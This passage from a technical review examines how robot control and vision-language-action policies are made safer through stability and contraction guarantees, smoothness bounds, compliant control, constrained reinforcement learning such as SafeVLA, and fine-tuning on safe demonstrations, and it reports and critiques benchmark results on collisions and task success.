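The experiments in *EquiVLA*, *SAVLA* and *SymVD* measure task success or reward and do not report collisions or other harm. Task success is a poor substitute for measuring harm directly. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulation in which collisions do not end an episode, so the robot can reach its goal by passing through a pillar. Its success rate can stay near 100% even when it collides in 80% of episodes.

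*Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured collisions in swarms of simulated drones that learned to fly to targets. Two kinds of symmetric policy had average collision rates of 2.5% and 4.2%, compared with 7.4% to 16.1% for the other policies. In swarms of 128 drones, the rate was about 16% for the symmetric policies and 35% to 40% for the others. The researchers explain that collisions are rare during training, so an ordinary network gets too few examples to learn to avoid them. A symmetric network can apply what it learns from each example in every direction.

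This is the best evidence here that symmetry can make a learned policy safer, but the drones' training included collision avoidance as an objective. Behaviour cloning has no such objective, so a robot foundation model trained this way can only generalise whatever care its demonstrators took. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead proposes building symmetry into learned barrier functions, whose training examples concern safety.

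The same experiment would be easy to run for robot arms. Testing EquiVLA and SAVLA on SafeLIBERO with the scenes and obstacles rotated to unfamiliar angles would show whether their higher success rates come with fewer collisions.

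## Stability and smoothness built into the motion

Symmetry does not determine the shape of each motion, but designers can restrict the shape too. They can require every motion to end at the goal, limit how sharply the policy's output can change with its input, or have the policy output a smooth curve instead of separate actions.

### Velocity fields that lead to the goal

Suppose a policy assigns a velocity to every position $x$ of the gripper, so that $\dot x = f(x)$. The gripper converges to a goal $x^*$ from every starting point if there is a Lyapunov function $V$ that falls along every path:

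$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \dot V = \nabla V(x)^{\mathsf T} f(x) < 0 \;\text{ for all } x \neq x^* .$$

For convergence from any distance, $V$ must also grow without limit far from the goal. The squared distance to the goal is a valid choice of $V$ for $f(x) = -2(x-x^*)$. Under this rule, a gripper that starts 30 cm from its goal is about 4 cm away after one second. If somebody pushes it aside, it converges to the goal from its new position, even if no demonstration showed the way back.

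*Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* (2024) traces this approach to the stable estimator of dynamical systems (SEDS), which Khansari-Zadeh and Billard introduced in 2011. SEDS builds $f$ from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and fits it to the demonstrations under the constraint that every path converges to the goal. According to *Comparison of Motion Encoding Frameworks on Human Manipulation Actions* (2022), the fitted model always converges, but the fitting can fail.

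SEDS uses a simple quadratic $V$, so it can only model motions that always get closer to the goal (*Learning Contracting Vector Fields For Stable Imitation Learning*, 2018). That rules out many ordinary movements. For example, a gripper beside an open box may start 10 cm from a goal inside it but have to rise 15 cm to clear the wall, which puts it 18 cm from the goal.

Later methods measure distance to the goal in a warped space. An invertible network $\psi$ learns to warp the workspace so that the demonstrated curves approach the goal steadily, and the Lyapunov function becomes $V(x) = \|\psi(x)-\psi(x^*)\|^2$. *Let the Dynamics Flow* (Pérez-Dattari, Leiva et al., 2026) combines this idea with flow matching. Its hard version corrects the velocity during generation so that $V$ falls, while its soft version only penalises violations during training.

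They compared both with the same kind of flow-matching policy without stability terms. The table shows the share of simulated runs that missed the goal, including runs from states far from the demonstrations:

| Test | Unconstrained | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting motions in a plane | 40.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Plane motions with several routes | 28.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pouring, with position and orientation | 21.4% | under 0.13% | under 0.03% |
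| Chemical reaction with 1,682 state variables | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |

The last row shows how a penalty differs from a constraint. Some runs of the soft version, which uses a penalty, settled at a false goal that training had not removed.

In the pouring task, the policy with the hard constraint deviated from the demonstrations about 60% more than the unconstrained policy, and it ran at 13 updates a second instead of 148. Because the robot holds each command until the next update, it can also overshoot the goal. If the goal is 1 cm away and each command lasts 50 ms, a robot moving faster than 40 cm/s will pass the goal and end up farther from it than before. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues therefore also require each step to end closer to the goal, measured in the warped space.

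### Returning to the demonstrated path

Stability fixes where a motion ends but says little about how it gets there. Contraction is a stronger condition, which makes the paths themselves converge. A system is contracting at rate $\gamma$ if any two of its paths satisfy

$$\|x^a(t)-x^b(t)\| \leq \alpha\, e^{-\gamma t}\,\|x^a(0)-x^b(0)\|$$

for some constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$ per second, a gripper that starts 10 cm from another path is at most 1.4 cm from it after one second.

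*Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni et al., 2024) builds this contraction condition into a neural network. A formula converts freely chosen parameters into weights that always give a contracting system, and the layers that follow preserve that property, so ordinary training can't break contraction.

They tested the policy on handwriting and on recorded joint motions of simulated robot arms. New starting states lay near a demonstrated one, at a distance of up to 10% of its magnitude. The table shows the mean squared deviation from the demonstrations:

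| Policy | Handwriting, known starts | Handwriting, new starts | Arm joints, known starts | Arm joints, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.04 | 8.63 | 1.75 | 44.98 |
| SNDS (stable) | 0.02 | 2.73 | 2.42 | 6.88 |
| SDS-EF (stable) | 0.03 | 1.78 | 3.30 | 11.10 |
| Contracting | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 2.68 |

The policies performed similarly on the handwriting they were trained on, but with a fairly small change in starting state, the error of behaviour cloning was 27 times that of the contracting policy. Abyaneh and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the expected error of 0.49 for handwriting and 2.91 for the arm joints. They estimated $\alpha$ by sampling, so these values are not strict guarantees.

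Contraction makes it hard for a policy to represent several routes. Two grippers that start 1 cm apart must move further apart to pass a bottle on opposite sides, but contraction pulls their paths together. When Abyaneh and colleagues trained a policy on many demonstrations, it contracted to an average of them. Like an average of individual actions, that average can lead into an obstacle that every demonstrator avoided. Stability alone allows both routes, and the flow-matching policies of Pérez-Dattari and colleagues learned motions with three to six intersecting paths.

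### A stable path through an obstacle

Suppose the goal is 60 cm away and a wine glass stands halfway along the straight line to it. Under $f(x) = -2(x-x^*)$, the squared distance to the goal falls from 0.36 m² at the start to 0.09 m² at the glass, and keeps falling as the gripper pushes through. The motion satisfies every Lyapunov condition because those conditions concern convergence to the goal, not collisions. A contracting policy can pull the arm back onto a demonstrated path even if somebody has since put a glass there.

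Pérez-Dattari and colleagues saw something similar on a real humanoid robot. They trained the hard version on 15 demonstrations of inserting a cylinder into a container and tested it from familiar and unfamiliar poses, with disturbances along the way. They give no exact counts, but report that it succeeded from most starting poses. A handful of runs failed because the robot reached the limits of its workspace or collided with itself, and the stability condition covers neither problem.

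A safety layer can add the missing constraints, but the combined system may lose its guarantee of reaching the goal. For example, if a control barrier function stops the gripper in front of the glass, $V$ stops decreasing before the gripper reaches the goal.

### From metric states to images

These stability results come from small policies that receive exact positions, joint angles or other state variables, whereas a VLA receives images. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a VLA as the controller of a physical system whose hidden state $x$ reaches the network only through observations $o = h(x)$. A designer needs the state to check that $V$ falls, but an image may look the same whether an apple lies 1 cm or 3 cm behind a box.

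The robot's joint angles are available, so a designer could impose stability on the arm alone. But the goal depends on the objects and the instruction, and it changes during the task. To put an apple in a box, the gripper first has to reach the apple, which may mean moving away from the box. Each subtask would need its own goal and Lyapunov function, and the system would need a way to determine when to switch between them.

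The same paper names a control Lyapunov function as an example of a hidden quantity that researchers might look for inside a VLA. A value decoded from the network would be an estimate, and a falling estimate doesn't prove that the robot is getting closer to its goal.

### Limiting the reaction to input errors

A policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \leq L\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

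for any two inputs. Suppose the input is the position of a cup, the output is the gripper's velocity, and $L$ is 2 m/s per metre. If the camera places the cup 3 cm from its true position, the command changes by at most $2 \times 0.03 = 0.06$ m/s, or 6 cm/s. This holds for cup positions outside the training data as well. However, the bound only compares two commands. If the command for the true position drives the gripper into the cup at 50 cm/s, the command for the wrong position may do so at 44 or 56 cm/s.

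The bound can also prevent a necessary reaction. With the same $L$, the policy can't reduce the speed from 50 cm/s to zero until its input has changed by at least 25 cm. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) explains that no single constant suits all parts of the input space, so a global limit can exclude the best policy.

Smoothness can also cause a collision. Suppose a policy assigns exactly one command to each position, and steers left around a bottle from some positions and right from others. If the command changes continuously, its sideways part must be zero somewhere in between, and from there the gripper heads straight for the bottle. With a Lipschitz constant of $L = 2$, the sideways speed is at most 2 cm/s anywhere within 1 cm of that point. A policy that samples its actions, as in flow matching, can avoid this because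 it can choose either left or right from the same position.

Spectral normalisation enforces a Lipschitz bound whatever the network's weights are. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes the method, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Three layers with largest singular values of 2, 3 and 1.5 could amplify an input change up to ninefold. After the division, they can't amplify it at all, provided the activation functions don't either.

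Many developers use penalties instead, which make the limit a soft constraint. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), and different regions need different limits. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes L2C2, a method that penalises the largest reaction to small changes around the states the robot visits. In humanoid robots, developers have used such limits mainly to reduce oscillation (*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, 2026).

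*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports measured constants for policies on three manipulation tasks, using three network architectures. Flow-based policies had lower average constants than policies trained by plain regression in all nine comparisons. On the Push-T task, the averages were 0.22 to 0.82 for flow and 0.52 to 1.33 for regression. On the Kitchen task, they were 11.4 to 13.3 for flow and 13.4 to 15.4 for regression, but these differences were smaller than the reported spread. The measurements describe typical sensitivity and do not bound the worst case. The policies again received state variables, not images.

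With images, the distance between inputs no longer has a physical meaning. In a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, turning on a lamp that brightens every pixel by 0.1 changes the image by a distance of $0.1 \times 224 = 22.4$. Adding a dark glass that covers 10 × 10 bright pixels changes it by at most 10. If a designer sets $L$ so that the lamp can alter the command by no more than 5 cm/s, the glass can alter it by no more than 2.2 cm/s, so the policy can barely respond to the glass.

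### Curves instead of separate actions

Some large policies now use priors on the shape of the motion. These priors come from earlier work on motion primitives, reusable templates for movements. The best-known kind, the dynamic movement primitive, adds a learned push to a simulated damped spring that pulls the arm toward its goal. The push fades over time, so the spring eventually brings the arm to the goal, but the motion increasingly departs from the learned one (*From Obstacle Avoidance To Motion Learning Using Local Rotation of Dynamical Systems*, 2022).

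*Vela* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA to output a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The network predicts 12 control points and a duration of 16 to 40 action steps, and a fixed formula turns them into commands. Durations are longer for smooth movements and shorter for delicate ones. Within each curve, velocity and acceleration change without jumps.

They tested it on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with five levels of increasingly unfamiliar scenes:

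| Policy | Steps between predictions | Average success | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | up to 10 | 39.3% | 18.0% |
| π0.5, spline fitted to its output | up to 25 | 40.0% | 21.9% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned to output splines | up to 25 | 42.0% | 22.5% |
| Vela, pretrained on splines | up to 25 | 45.3% | 27.1% |

Vela's pretraining data differed from π0.5's, so splines alone don't explain its lead. The closest comparison is between the two middle rows, where learning to output splines added two percentage points. The longer interval between predictions is a drawback for safety, because at 20 actions a second the arm can act on old images for 1.25 seconds instead of 0.5.

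In *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe each segment of a motion by its position and velocity at both ends. They added this structure to π0.5 in two ways. One version predicts a curve plus a correction at every step. The other predicts the curve only during training, as an extra task, and generates ordinary action chunks when the robot runs.

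| Policy | LIBERO-plus, all changes | LIBERO-plus, changed robot start | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Curve in the output | 85.0% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Curve only in training | 90.9% | 85.4% | 90.0% |

LIBERO-plus changes the camera, lighting, layout and other features of familiar tasks. Both versions helped when the robot started in a different position, but only the training exercise improved the overall result. The real-robot figures come from 15 runs on each of four tasks. Median jerk in standard LIBERO fell by 11%, from 0.00046 to 0.00041, so smoother motion may explain only part of the improvement. Lv and colleagues conclude that the curve works best as a bias during learning, where it does not limit what the robot can do.

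Even an exact curve can cause a collision. Suppose a gripper is 2 cm above a table and descending at 20 cm/s, and a Hermite curve brings it to rest at the same height one second later. The velocity term lowers the path by up to $\tfrac{4}{27} \times 20 \approx 3$ cm, so the smooth path goes about 1 cm below the table's surface.

Vela uses B-splines, which make this easier to check. Every point on the curve is a weighted average of the control points, so if all 12 control points lie above the table, the whole curve does too. The same test doesn't work for a bottle, because a curve with control points on either side of the bottle can pass through it. Neither study reports collision rates, so their success rates don't show whether these priors make a VLA safer.

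### Compliant control

A compliant robot yields when it touches something. An impedance controller achieves this by making the arm behave like a spring and damper:

$$F = K(x_{\text{target}} - x) - D\dot x ,$$

where $K$ is the stiffness and $D$ the damping. If a policy sends the gripper to a target 2 cm below the tabletop, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m presses it against the table with 20 N. At 200 N/m, the force is 4 N. The policy has made the same mistake in both cases, but compliance reduces the damage. The formula gives the force once the arm has come to rest, and the first impact also depends on the arm's mass and speed.

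*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) adds such a controller to existing VLAs. A vision-language model sets the stiffness and damping based on the images and the task, and these values are then adjusted using force measurements to keep contact forces below a threshold. The paper reports higher success rates and fewer force violations in simulation and on real robots. In *CompVLA* (2026), the VLA itself learns the compliance. An added network outputs the stiffness and a virtual displacement, which shifts the target so that the arm presses with a chosen force. For example, an arm with a stiffness of 500 N/m wipes a table with 5 N of force when the target is 1 cm below the surface.

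Learned compliance is a soft constraint because the network can set the stiffness badly. Engineers can add a hard constraint by capping the controller's inputs. If the stiffness never exceeds 500 N/m and the target never lies more than 2 cm from the gripper's actual position, the spring can't press with more than 10 N, whatever the policy commands. Capping the stiffness also limits how accurately the robot can hold its position under load. At 200 N/m, an unexpected load of half a kilogram pulls the gripper about 2.5 cm below its target, enough to knock over a glass that the planned path would have cleared.

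## Safety learned from data and training objectives

The mechanisms so far restrict the policy's output, its network or the controller that carries out its commands. Training can add soft constraints, which make safe actions more likely without ruling any action out. Developers can add a penalty for accidents to the training objective or fine-tune the policy on demonstrations that avoid accidents.

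### Limiting the expected cost

Safe reinforcement learning usually starts from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step $t$, the robot receives a reward $r_t$ for progress on its task and a cost $c_t$ for any safety violation. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \leq b ,$$

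where $b$ is the permitted cost and $\gamma$ is the discount.

This constraint limits the average cost per episode. If the cost is an undiscounted count of collisions and $b$ is 0.01 per episode, the policy may cause an average of 100 collisions per 10,000 episodes. The constraint doesn't distinguish between 100 episodes with one collision each and one episode with 100.

When taking risks increases reward, the best policy under a limit on average collisions will usually reach that limit. For example, suppose a robot can carry a plate past a vase by a short route, with a 90% success rate and 0.05 collisions per episode, or by a long route, with an 80% success rate and 0.002 collisions per episode. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, the best policy takes the short route in one episode out of six. It succeeds 81.7% of the time and causes an average of 100 collisions per 10,000 episodes,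 the most the limit allows. A hard constraint that blocked the short route would reduce the average to 20 collisions.

Discounting can loosen the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts 5% as much as one at the start, so the same limit would allow a collision at that step in one of every five episodes.

Training algorithms often replace the constraint with a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ changes during training. With $J_r$ for the expected reward and $J_c$ for the expected cost, the problem becomes

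$$\min_\pi\,\max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; -J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big) .$$

This expression is called the Lagrangian. After each round of training, the algorithm adds a multiple of $J_c - b$ to $\lambda$, so the penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks while the policy is below it. In the vase example, both routes score equally at $\lambda \approx 2.1$. A fixed weight slightly below that would make the policy always choose the short route, and one slightly above would make it always choose the long one. Once training ends, $\lambda$ is no longer used, and nothing checks the robot's actions against the limit.

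### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a mobile robot with an arm. Training started from SPOC, the imitation-trained policy also used in the temporal-logic tests. SPOC chooses from 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm forward or moving the arm 2 cm. The robot had to find an object in a house, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch one from another place.

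A reinforcement learner learns to avoid only the violations it experiences, so the researchers needed scenes that provoke them. They drew on 150,000 simulated homes and a library of 800,000 objects, and looked for five kinds of hazard:

- corners where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly
- blind spots, where the robot hits something it saw earlier but no longer has in view
- fragile collections, where handling one object knocks over its neighbours
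- critical points, such as a knife on the edge of a table that falls if the robot bumps the table
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove, which the robot must not touch

Short programs detect the violations. To find unstable objects, for instance, the simulator gives every object a tiny push and marks those that move. Each violation has a cost of 1, however serious it is. If a violation unfolds over several steps, the cost is assigned to the last step.

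SafeVLA's training limited safety violations to 20% of the number recorded for the same SPOC policy after FLaRe, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards only task success. On the search task, that number was 11.6 per episode, so the limit still allowed about 2.3.

The researchers tested the policies in homes that were not in the training data, with 171 to 200 episodes per task. Each cell gives task success first and the average cost per episode second:

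| Policy | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA committed 84% fewer safety violations than FLaRe and had a success rate about three percentage points higher. Its adjustable penalty also outperformed every fixed penalty that met the same limit. Still, eight violations per fetching episode would be unacceptable in a real home, even if several came from one long scrape along a wall.

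The training scenes mattered as much as the constraint. Training the policy in single rooms without the five hazards raised its cost on the search task from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered its success rate to 64.5%. Those rooms were also simpler in other ways, so the missing hazards may not explain the whole difference.

During training, the method adds up all the costs and applies one multiplier to the sum, so frequent violations dominate. Its average cost from corners was 0.54, compared with 7.79 for FLaRe, but its contact with dangerous equipment was higher, at 0.065 per episode compared with 0.020. That increase could be due to chance because such contact is rare. However, a limit on the sum would allow fewer minor violations to offset more serious ones, even though touching a lit stove is worse than brushing a wall. Separate limits for each hazard would prevent this. Zhang and colleagues leave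 weighting costs by severity to future work.

### Unfamiliar colours, places and rules

Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test homes. On average, the cost of the search task rose from 1.9 to 2.9. New colours alone raised the cost of picking up objects from 0.4 to 1.8 and brought the cost of fetching to 15.3. No objects moved, so the safest action was the same as before. The policy's safe behaviour therefore depended partly on how the homes looked. Even in the altered homes, the policy was much safer than FLaRe had been in the unaltered ones.

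A harder test used 81 types of place, including shops and hospitals. SafeVLA averaged 1.0 violations per episode, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe, while both policies completed a little under 40% of the tasks. On tasks designed to be practically impossible, FLaRe's violations rose to 71.7 per episode as the robot kept colliding with things. SafeVLA averaged 2.2, because the robot usually explored for a while and then stopped.

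The SafeVLA paper also counted violations of five rules not used in training, such as hitting a wall or getting stuck in a doorway. SafeVLA's cost under these rules was 0.53, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the training rules already covered more than 95% of these violations, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that differ from those in training.

All these figures come from simulation. The researchers also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles, but they give no success or collision rates. For this transfer, they used a separate network to convert camera images into object positions, which removed much of the difficulty of perceiving the real scene. The simulated results are good evidence that training can reduce violations across many rooms, but they don't establish a collision rate for any real robot.

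*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalising average cost tends to leave some violations or make the policy too cautious. It learns a reachability value from images, which estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure. Training maximises reward where this value indicates safety and teaches recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the images for safety, so nobody has to label them by hand. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports 57% lower cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. The learned value shapes training, but it is still a soft constraint on the resulting policy.

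### Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations

Imitation can teach avoidance without any accidents if someone can produce enough safe demonstrations. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) generated them with a motion planner. For each task, a person specified only a few key gripper poses, such as the grasp and the release. The planner had the exact position of every obstacle and computed collision-free paths between variants of these poses. This took 1.8 minutes of human work per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for operating the robot by hand. After people screened the results, 19,664 demonstrations of 40 tasks remained.

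The benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five suites. Four test physical safety: grasping objects in suitable places, working with a person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a human hand that holds an object in mid-air. The fifth tests whether models refuse dangerous instructions. Each suite has three levels of difficulty, and the hardest level never appears in the fine-tuning data. Any violation, such as a forbidden contact or too much gripper force, ends the episode as a failure, so the success rate counts only episodes completed without a violation.

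Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on the same demonstrations. The table shows safe success for five of them, first at the easiest level and then at the hardest:

| Policy | Grasping | Working with a person | Obstacles on the table | Hand-held obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 78.7% → 35.3% | 84.7% → 83.3% | 58.0% → 56.7% | 55.3% → 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.7% → 19.3% | 74.7% → 73.3% | 55.3% → 52.7% | 50.7% → 50.0% |
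| VLA-JEPA | 60.7% → 16.7% | 81.3% → 59.3% | 52.7% → 49.3% | 44.7% → 46.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.0% → 1.3% | 68.0% → 68.7% | 65.3% → 40.0% | 61.3% → 42.7% |
| π0 | 34.7% → 11.3% | 26.0% → 20.7% | 0.7% → 0.7% | 3.3% → 0.7% |

GR00T N1.5 scored slightly below its successor in most settings, UniVLA scored lower still, and the original OpenVLA failed in almost all of them. The same safe demonstrations produced very different policies. Differences in training may explain part of this, since π0 and π0.5 both trained for 30,000 steps but π0 processed only an eighth as many examples per step.

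To measure the effect of the safety data, the researchers also tested policies without any fine-tuning and policies fine-tuned on demonstrations without obstacles:

| Fine-tuning data | π0.5, safe success | π0.5, collisions | OpenVLA-OFT, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 18.7% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| 50 safe demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
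| 500 safe demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% | 11.7% |

The figures for π0.5 in the two lower rows come from the hardest level with hand-held obstacles. Cui and colleagues do not say which suite the upper rows cover, so the comparison is approximate. But a difference between suites would not easily explain the drop from about 60% to 10%. The drop shows that models learn something from demonstrations of avoidance that they do not learn from ordinary demonstrations.

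Using ten times as many safe demonstrations had a much smaller effect. Each setting normally has 150 episodes, so π0.5 had about 15 collisions instead of 19, a difference that could easily be chance. The planner itself, with exact positions, completed 87% of the episodes without a collision.

### New layouts and obstacle shapes

π0.5's safe success rate on the table fell by only about one percentage point with obstacle shapes that were absent from the fine-tuning data, though its pretraining data may have included similar objects. Unfamiliar orientations of the object to be grasped were much harder for every model in the table.

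Cui and colleagues also varied one feature at a time in the easiest tabletop tasks:

| Change | Safe success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| Different surroundings | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Unseen objects | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| Different camera view | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Different starting position of the robot | 60.3% | 4.7% |
| Different layout | 56.3% | 6.3% |

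With a new layout, collisions more than doubled while safe success barely changed. A test that counted only completed tasks would not have shown this increase. However, at 150 episodes per setting, collisions rose only from about 4 to 9 or 10, so the exact ranking of these changes is uncertain.

Even without any changes, about 39% of episodes ended with neither success nor a collision. The arm stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, got stuck in a position, or picked up the wrong object. The stricter safety filters left a similar share of tasks unfinished on SafeLIBERO. Learned avoidance can therefore cause much the same hesitation as an external safety filter.

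When all obstacles were removed from the table, π0.5 moved straight to its target, although its training demonstrations in that suite went around an obstacle. This suggests that it had not simply memorised detours.

The demonstrations also varied in texture, lighting, camera position, layout and starting pose, a technique called data augmentation or domain randomisation. All eight VLAs were trained with this variation, so comparing them does not show how much it contributed to safety. The studies of rotated training examples, smoothness penalties and curve prediction measured task success, oscillation or jerk, so they do not show how many collisions augmentation or regularisation prevents.

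### The dispute over scale

Some researchers expect larger models and more varied data to make hand-built structure unnecessary. The best-known general argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. He observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that used more computation eventually overtook systems with built-in human knowledge. The essay is about performance rather than safety, but applied to robots, it suggests that a policy with enough experience will learn to avoid tables and people without anyone describing them in equations.

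Recent results give this view some support. The π0.7 model completed 60 to 80% of tasks that its training data did not cover. Cui and colleagues credit π0.5's lead in their benchmark to its training on internet data and on planning smaller steps. They also increased the number of demonstrations tenfold and concluded from the results that more data can improve both success and safety.

Tölle and colleagues object that a policy should not have to relearn known limits and that some situations are too dangerous to demonstrate responsibly. *VLSA* makes a related objection to SafeVLA. Reinforcement learning may improve safety, but no explicit mechanism enforces a boundary while the robot is running, so its behaviour still depends on the network's output.

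Simulation weakens the argument about dangerous demonstrations. SafeVLA learned from thousands of simulated accidents, and a planner can demonstrate how to avoid a virtual hand. But developers still have to think of the hazard and put it in the simulator. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 ordinary episodes, a dataset the size of *LIBERO-Safety*'s has only about an 18% chance of containing it. Developers who know about the situation can add more examples, but then they may also be able to write a constraint. Training has an advantage over constraints when developers can recognise an accident, such as a spill, but cannot say which motions lead to it.

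The argument about known limits is harder to answer with more training data. If each further tenfold increase in demonstrations cut OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate by the same proportion as the one Cui and colleagues measured, getting from 11.7% to 0.1% would take about nine more increases, or a billion times as much data. Two measurements don't establish a trend, and new kinds of scenes may help more than extra runs of the same 40 tasks. Still, a safety layer can enforce a joint limit from the first day, without anyone having to estimate how much data a model would need to learn it.

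Large-scale pretraining also did not produce reliable avoidance by itself. After fine-tuning on obstacle-free demonstrations, π0.5 still had a 60.3% collision rate. It had been trained on similar movements on the same robot, but its general knowledge of objects did not make it go around them. The 75.7% collision rate without fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because the policy completed only 0.7% of its tasks and so had not adapted to the benchmark. Safe demonstrations fixed most of the problem. Advocates of scale can cite this result, but it supports training on the right data, and somebody again has to decide what that data should contain.

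### Do sequence models learn physical laws?

Whether scale can replace built-in structure depends partly on whether a network that predicts its training data well has also learned the rules behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They fine-tune a trained model many times on small artificial datasets and examine how it generalises from each.

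Suppose $\phi(x)$ is the true state behind an input $x$, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the planets behind a recorded orbit. In each artificial dataset $D$, the correct output depends only on that state. Let $\hat m_D$ be the model after fine-tuning on $D$. For simple yes-or-no outputs, the probe measures

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

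$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if the model treats two descriptions of the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes different states. Both need to be high, because a model that always gave the same answer would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). But a version of the probe for continuous outputs showed that the model generalised poorly with respect to the true state. Its predictions were also poor when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

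A search for a formula that fitted these predictions returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A simpler model that received the true state recovered this law every time.

A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the positions recorded for the force test may contain too little information about the mass to calculate the force. That cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas omitted the distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

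Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Trained models almost always predicted legal moves, but when researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. The models had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves.

Built-in structure can help with this problem. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network trained on orbital data did recover the law of gravity after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. The two studies used different networks and data, so this is not a controlled comparison.

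These experiments did not involve robots, and the result applies to them only partly. The transformer was trained on orbits it could not influence, while a robot's data include the effects of different actions. A robot also doesn't need the equations of motion to avoid a bottle, just as an Othello player needs only legal moves to keep playing. But not knowing them can be dangerous when the task changes. A policy may have learned to stop in time with a light cup without learning how mass affects braking, and then stop too late with a full saucepan. High success on familiar tasks would not reveal this gap.

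In the SafeVLA results, violations rose when only the colours changed and the physical state stayed the same. A policy whose behaviour depended only on the physical state would have acted as before. This is weaker evidence than a full probe, which would fine-tune the policy on many small tasks, such as judging the clearance between gripper and obstacle. Such a probe would show whether a VLA uses distance itself or cues that correlated with distance in its training data.

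### Combining training with built-in constraints

A filter enforces limits that engineers can write down, and training can reduce how often the filter has to act. Cui and colleagues combine the two for deployment on a real robot by adding a CBF filter that makes small corrections to the policy's action chunks. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues list safety-aware training and unified runtime safety systems among the field's open problems.

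Combining the two approaches could reduce collisions more than either does alone. In the original test of AEGIS, the filter removed about 62% of π0.5's collisions. If it removed the same share from a policy that collides in 10% of episodes, collisions would remain in about 4% of episodes. But that policy's collisions may be the difficult ones, which the filter is also more likely to miss.

Training can also help a policy perform well under corrections. In the temporal-logic tests, enforcing the rule reduced FLaRe's task success much less than SPOC's, although FLaRe's extra training had rewarded only task success.

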